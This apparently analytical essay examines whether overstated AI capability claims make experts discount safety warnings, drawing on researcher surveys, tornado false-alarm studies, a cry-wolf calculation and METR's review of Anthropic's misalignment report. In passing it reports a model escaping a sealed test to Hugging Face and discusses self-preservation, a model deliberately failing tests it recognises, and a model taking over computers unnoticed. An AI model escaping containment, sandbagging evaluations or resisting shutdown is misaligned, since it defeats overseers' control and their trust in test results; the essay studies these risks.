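2. Some of those claims go beyond the evidence.
3. Experts who notice this trust the speakers less.
4. They therefore discount the speakers' warnings.

The evidence supports the first two premises better than the last two.

### What experts hear in a warning

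In February and March 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, Gates (2022) interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. Nearly all were randomly selected from authors at two large machine learning conferences, and the invitation did not mention risk. Gates asked when AGI might arrive and then presented two arguments that AI could be dangerous. The first was that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and the second was that they will have an incentive to stop people from switching them off.

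Many of the researchers were not ready to take the prospect of AGI seriously until the field had advanced further. Some added that nobody can predict how future systems will fail until those systems are closer. Gates partly sympathized, since someone worrying about AI in the 1950s could hardly have prepared for methods that nobody had invented.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people who worked in or studied AI, about two-thirds of them academics. It found that 42% agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about. People who agreed were also more likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, with a correlation of 0.33. Beliefs about capability therefore seem to matter, but they account for only about 11% of the variation in how people judged the risks. 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic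 risks. At least 19% must have agreed with both statements, so some experts see a reason for concern even if AGI is far off.

Many of the people who warn about AI say their concern doesn't depend on AGI arriving soon. *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* introduces interviews with 20 people who study or advocate AI safety, conducted for MIT Technology Review after the disappointments of 2025. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said that the case for concern "isn't about imminence". Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, thought that AGI at any time in the next 30 years would justify having many people work on the problem now. These warnings still rest on the claim that people can build such systems at all, but many listeners hear them as predictions of when it will happen.

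### Whose claims went too far

The second premise needs little more support, since several of the claims in the previous section went beyond their evidence. But premature claims and safety warnings often come from different people.

Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, claimed that the model felt "like a PhD-level expert" in every topic. Many users were disappointed. David Sacks, then the Trump administration's AI czar, said that "the Doomer narratives were wrong", and his colleague Sriram Krishnan called the notion of imminent AGI "effectively proven wrong". They blamed people who warn about AI products, although Altman had made his claim to promote one. Neither Sacks nor Krishnan is an AI researcher, and both opposed strict regulation, so they may have been making a convenient argument rather than expressing a loss of trust.

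Some safety advocates had also expected faster progress. Most of the 20 interviewees said they expected dangerous systems to arrive slightly later than they had thought a year before. Soon afterwards, in early 2026, many experts suddenly began to predict that an intelligence explosion (runaway self-improvement by AI) was imminent, according to 80,000 Hours' *what the hell happened with agi timelines*.

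Sceptics made premature claims too, so a listener who kept an honest record would have to trust both sides less. Marcus quotes the writer Casey Mock, who says that the predictions of the "doomer community" have been wrong "nearly without exception". In the same essay, Marcus reprints a list of AI weaknesses from the summer of 2025 that includes reasoning and planning. He saw no evidence then that language models could outcompete human scientists except in menial work such as completing code. Within about 18 months, a language model had solved more planning problems than the best planning program, and an OpenAI system had disproved an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry.

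Critics also count some statements as failed predictions even though they were never predictions. The best-known open letters of 2023, one asking for a six-month pause and one calling extinction risk a global priority, gave no date for a disaster. That year Geoffrey Hinton expected AI smarter than people within 5 to 20 years, a range that runs to 2043. Other criticism is fairer. One 2023 policy proposal counted models trained with as little as 10²³ calculations as possible threats to humanity's existence, although Meta had already publicly released a model above that threshold.

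### From a failed claim to lost trust

How much trust a listener should lose depends on what the speaker claimed. Suppose a researcher thinks it equally likely that a speaker is careful or careless. When careful speakers say confidently that a model can do something, they are right 80% of the time. Careless speakers are right 20% of the time. After one such claim fails, the chance that this speaker is careful is

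(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 20%

Now suppose the speaker had instead warned of a 10% chance of disaster within ten years. When careful people give this warning, a disaster follows 10% of the time, and when careless people give it, 1% of the time. After ten quiet years, the chance that the speaker is careful is

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.99) ≈ 48%

One confident claim that turns out to be wrong should therefore reduce trust in a speaker far more than a warning about a small chance of a disaster that never happens. But listeners may treat any warning as a false alarm if the disaster doesn't happen.

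Most research on how people react to false alarms concerns the weather. Roughly three-quarters of tornado warnings in the United States have been false alarms. In 2009, Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings were false alarms. An increase of one standard deviation in that share was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths. Joseph Ripberger and colleagues found a likely reason in a 2015 survey of people in tornado-prone regions. Those who believed that the weather service often raised false alarms, or often missed tornadoes, trusted it less and were less inclined to take shelter.

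Other studies found smaller effects from false alarms. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter studied coastal residents of the Carolinas who had faced two hurricane evacuations in the summer of 1996. They reported in 1998 that an earlier false alarm had little influence on whether people left the next time. In a 2015 experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn, participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads. Slightly reducing the rate of false alarms had little effect on how often participants followed the advice they were given, but telling them the probability of frost improved their decisions.

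False tornado alarms can thus lead to deaths, but people don't stop listening after a few of them. The comparison with AI is loose because residents learn within hours whether a tornado came, whereas warnings about AI may take decades to test. AI researchers can also examine the models and the arguments themselves, while residents can't check a tornado forecast.

The evidence from AI researchers is less direct. Gates found that they were very often frustrated with the public perception of AI, and that many complained of fear-based talk and comparisons with *The Terminator*. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) report asking thousands of researchers in 2024 for their single biggest worry about AI. Hype was named by 5.1% and existential risk by 3%. Exaggeration clearly annoys some experts, but these answers don't show whether it changed what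 they thought of any warning.

In a small experiment within Field's survey, each participant read one of four short texts, assigned at random, and rated the same statements about AI before and after. One text came from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a dramatic account of very powerful AI in the near future. Another was Russell's explanation of why advanced AI might not do what people want. The third was an older warning about other technologies, and the fourth, for comparison, was a news article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Some readers objected strongly to their text. One wrote that it extrapolated "naively from a graph" and that anyone with a scientific brain knows you cannot do that.

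If bold forecasts put experts off, those who read Aschenbrenner's text should have become less concerned than those who read the other texts. Opinions hardly changed in any group, and the slight overall shift was towards more concern. But only 87 people got past this part of the survey, or about 22 per text, so the experiment could have detected only a large change. It also couldn't test how experts react to a failed forecast, because nobody yet knew how this one would turn out.

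A direct test would show some experts a capability claim that had failed and others one that had held up, then have both groups judge the same safety warning. Half of each group would hear it from the person who had made the claim and half from someone else. Gates, Field and O'Donovan and colleagues ran no such test, so their results don't measure how much premature claims weaken trust in warnings. The third premise is plausible, and the tornado research gives it some support, but the size of the effect among AI experts is unknown.

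### Whether experts discount the warnings

The surveys don't show experts' concern falling as claims failed, which we would expect if the fourth premise were true and the effect large. AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) gives the results of the group's 2024 survey of 1,580 people who had presented papers at major conferences. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would wipe out humanity or leave it powerless in a similarly lasting and serious way, and 72% wanted safety research to have higher priority.

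Earlier figures from the same series are lower. In 2016, the median researcher put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5%, and Field reports that roughly 40% of respondents to a later survey put the chance of a catastrophe above 10%. The comparison is rough because the questions changed and many people answer exactly 10%, which counts as "at least 10%" but not as "more than 10%". Concern may also have risen because models improved, and it might have risen further if nobody had exaggerated.

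O'Donovan and colleagues object that AI Impacts treats researchers as able to predict the future, and that asking for a probability hides how uncertain and diverse their views are. AI Impacts' *FAQ* attributes doubts about its method to misunderstandings. O'Donovan and colleagues wrote to 99,516 people who had published AI papers in the summer of 2024 and analysed 4,260 responses. Only 3% of respondents worried most about existential risk. This is compatible with the AI Impacts result, because a researcher can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry most about criminals using AI, which is already happening. Most respondents (87%) believed that AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks.

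Both surveys predate the disappointment over GPT-5. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, just as GPT-5 came out. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. But only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and the interviewers had sought out many of them because they worked on related subjects.

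Warnings then became more common among the people closest to the technology. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). In September, Paul Christiano, a well-known safety researcher, saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) described a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems.

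People who sign statements and answer surveys about risk may care about it more than their colleagues do. Even so, these reactions are hard to reconcile with a widespread loss of trust after 2025. One reason may be that experts, unlike the villagers in the fable, can check a warning themselves. A researcher who doubts the speaker can still study the argument or test the model. Five or six months after Gates's interviews, 51% of the participants who replied said the conversation had a lasting effect on their beliefs.

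### Other reasons for distrust

Experts may reject warnings for reasons unrelated to earlier claims, such as unfamiliarity with the arguments. Field found that 63% of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. It is the idea that an AI with almost any goal will find it useful to preserve itself and gain resources. Among respondents who knew a fair amount about scalable oversight (ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off" a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

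Field suggests that scepticism may stem more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement, but the evidence is modest. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at only −0.23 with the belief that risks are overstated, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. Part of that correlation may come from the ten or so safety researchers in the sample, who know the terms through their work and chose that work because they were concerned. Concern may also lead people to read the arguments, rather than reading them causing concern. If unfamiliarity were the main obstacle, reading Russell's text should have changed more minds than it did, though a short passage does less to correct unfamiliarity than an hour's conversation.

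Another possible reason for distrust is the suspicion that safety warnings are financially motivated, which dominated the debate in autumn 2026. On 8 September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and posted that AI developers sincerely think their technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces the post, which continues, "This is not a marketing stunt." Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years above 10%.

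In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, the science writer Philip Ball (2026) objects to how the media handled these statements. He accepts that both men were sincere but thinks that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators. He complains that nobody asked how Hubinger had arrived at a figure that seemed "plucked out of thin air". He also worries that talk of extinction draws attention away from fraud, deepfakes and other harms that already need urgent legislation.

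When CNN asked Coxon how AI could lead to extinction, he pointed to an OpenAI model that had got out of a sealed test and into the data platform Hugging Face. Ball found this example feeble. He cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who explained that OpenAI had switched off the usual safeguards and accidentally left the model a route to the internet. The incident is therefore good evidence that the model could find and use an opening, but much weaker evidence that it could have defeated proper security. This is another case of a skill shown under easy conditions being used to support a far broader claim. But the people in charge of dangerous systems will sometimes make mistakes like OpenAI's, so a model that can exploit them is a fair reason for concern.

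In his October essay, Alexander answers the more cynical view that companies spread fear to raise their share prices or to get competitors banned. He points out that most of the 1,580 researchers in the AI Impacts survey had no company affiliation. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, was discussing the danger in 2013, before Anthropic or OpenAI existed. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares.

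These facts make it very unlikely that the warnings began as a sales strategy. They also count against Ball's claim, made in October in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, that the AI industry itself imposed the story of extinction. Ball notes there that the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the same warning in a 2014 book, before today's leading AI companies had much to sell. The industry may still have made the story more prominent.

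Alexander's claim that outside experts are "just as concerned" as those inside companies is less well supported. In the 2025 interviews, academic researchers were more sceptical of an intelligence explosion than those at leading labs. In Field's survey, by contrast, the 18 industry respondents were slightly more likely than academics to call catastrophic risks overstated. Both samples are tiny, and neither supports the simple explanation that money determines who worries.

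Whether listeners trust a warning depends on what they believe about the speaker's motives. An expert who suspects that a company's warning is a sales pitch will discount it even if Alexander is right about its origin, and even if the company has never made a premature claim. People who give up money to speak, as Kokotajlo was prepared to do, can more easily overcome that suspicion.

A low ranking for existential risk is poor evidence that experts distrust safety warnings, because some accept the warnings and still put other problems first. In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, 10.6% worried most about malicious use, 8.8% about misinformation and 7.1% about jobs. Several of Gates's interviewees thought misuse was a bigger danger than badly designed systems, and others were more concerned about nuclear weapons, partly because Russia invaded Ukraine during the interviews.

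### How many false alarms are worth it

Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, has argued that people are too afraid of seeming to cry wolf. If losing the flock is a hundred times as bad as a false alarm, then it is worth accepting up to 99 false alarms to stop one attack. The shepherd should therefore shout whenever the chance of a wolf is above 1%.

This assumes that the villagers still come running after the 99th false alarm. Suppose instead that each false alarm multiplies the chance that they come by r. After n false alarms, the net benefit of having raised all the alarms, including the real one, is

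100 × rⁿ − (n + 1)

| Loss of response after each false alarm | r | Most false alarms worth accepting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 99 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 55 |
| 5% | 0.95 | 25 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 16 |
| 20% | 0.80 | 9 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 4 |

Even a small loss of trust rules out most of the false alarms that would otherwise be acceptable. It also raises the probability of danger needed to justify the next alarm. If each false alarm reduces the villagers' response rate by 10%, then after ten false alarms they come only 35% of the time, and the shepherd should shout only if the chance of a wolf is above about 3%.

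High stakes can't compensate for experts ignoring warnings, even if extinction is far more than a hundred times as bad as a false alarm. When trust falls by 10% with each false alarm, making the harm 10,000 times greater raises the limit only from 16 false alarms to 88.

The limit is higher if an ignored alarm does no harm, as when someone calls for a pause in AI development and nobody agrees to it. With a 10% loss of response, the limit rises from 16 to 22. None of the surveys gives a value of r for AI experts, and the research on hurricanes and tornadoes suggests that it varies a great deal between settings.

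The villagers may also weigh the flock against a run up the hill differently from the shepherd. If the flock is worth only ten times as much to them as the run, they will stop coming long before the shepherd thinks they should. An AI company is in a similar position, because it bears most of the burden of a pause while everyone shares the benefit.

A successful warning can look like a false alarm. In the late 1990s programmers spent years repairing software that recorded the year with two digits and might have failed in 2000. Little went wrong, and many people concluded there had been nothing to fear. If developers respond to a warning about AI by adding safeguards, and no harm follows, outsiders may not be able to tell whether the safeguards worked or the danger was never real.

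### Warnings that state a condition

Waiting until tests confirm a dangerous skill would avoid many false alarms, but it could leave too little time to act. Laws, security measures and international agreements take years, while models improve within months. One way to warn early without claiming too much is to use a conditional warning, such as "if a system can do X, then Y could follow". In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Holden Karnofsky proposed a similar form for company and government policy, with a measured capability triggering a promised safeguard.

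Take the warning "AI will soon let criminals shut down hospitals". It combines three statements that need different evidence:

- **A link:** if a model can break into a well-defended hospital network in at least one of 20 attempts, without expert help, criminals who have the model could shut hospitals down.
- **A measurement:** the best current model succeeds in none of 20 attempts.
- **A forecast:** there is a 30% chance that some model will meet the condition within two years.

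Hospital engineers can dispute the link, perhaps because their hospital could restore its systems within an hour. Other testers can repeat the measurement with a better harness. If no model meets the condition within two years, the forecaster loses a little credibility, but the link is as sound as before. When a warning combines the link, the measurement and the forecast in one sentence, a failure in any of them seems to discredit the whole warning.

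Conditional warnings also have weaknesses. If nobody can test the condition, as in "if AI becomes superintelligent", the speaker can never be proved wrong, so listeners have good reason to give the warning little weight. A model may also meet the condition before anyone tests it properly. The speaker should therefore choose a condition that models will probably meet well before they can cause the harm, such as breaking into a single poorly defended computer. Some campaigners also object that cautious language doesn't move politicians. The road-salting experiment suggests that stating a probability can make people more willing to act on advice, but its participants saw the results of their choices night after night, which politicians seldom do.

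*Pacing the Frontier* comes close to this form. Its signatories write that AI companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research" and that the effect on progress is hard to predict. They ask the US government to support work on ways to slow AI development if that becomes necessary. Their request would still make sense if automation took ten years longer than the companies expect. Coxon's post reports what his colleagues believe, with a date, but names no skill that anyone could test, so no test result can support it or count against it. Because he wrote "could", an uneventful decade would not strictly refute him, though many people would remember his post as a failed prediction.

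Someone who says that a model can already do something dangerous should have measured it first, because others can check the claim and will lose a lot of trust if it is wrong. There is much less reason to delay a warning about what later models might do, provided the warning includes a condition and an honest probability.

### When a missing skill supports a claim of low risk

Tests of component skills can also be reassuring. If a disaster would require a model to do several things well, and the model clearly can't do one of them, the risk from that route is low. For example, a model that can't carry out a long plan without people noticing is unlikely to take control of a company's computers, even if it is an excellent programmer. Showing that one necessary skill is missing takes much less evidence than showing general capability.

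METR relied on an argument of this kind in its October 2026 review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's risk report. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic had claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and on its training of the models to behave well. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect the risk if it were higher. Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

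It is also hard to prove that a model lacks a skill. A model that fails all of 100 independent attempts at a task could still have a true success rate of about 3%, because a model with that rate would fail all 100 about one time in 20. Over 10,000 real attempts, a 3% rate would mean about 300 successes. The model might also succeed with a better harness, or it might have recognised the test and failed on purpose. An assurance that the model lacks the skill would probably damage trust too if it proved wrong, as missed tornadoes did for the weather service.

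The argument that risk is low because models lack a skill holds only until a model acquires it. METR's judgement applied to the models of July 2026, and by November Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2, which set a new record on Epoch AI's index of overall capability. Once models have the skills needed to cause a catastrophe, the case for low risk will have to rest on safeguards and on evidence about how the models behave, where METR found Anthropic's case weakest.
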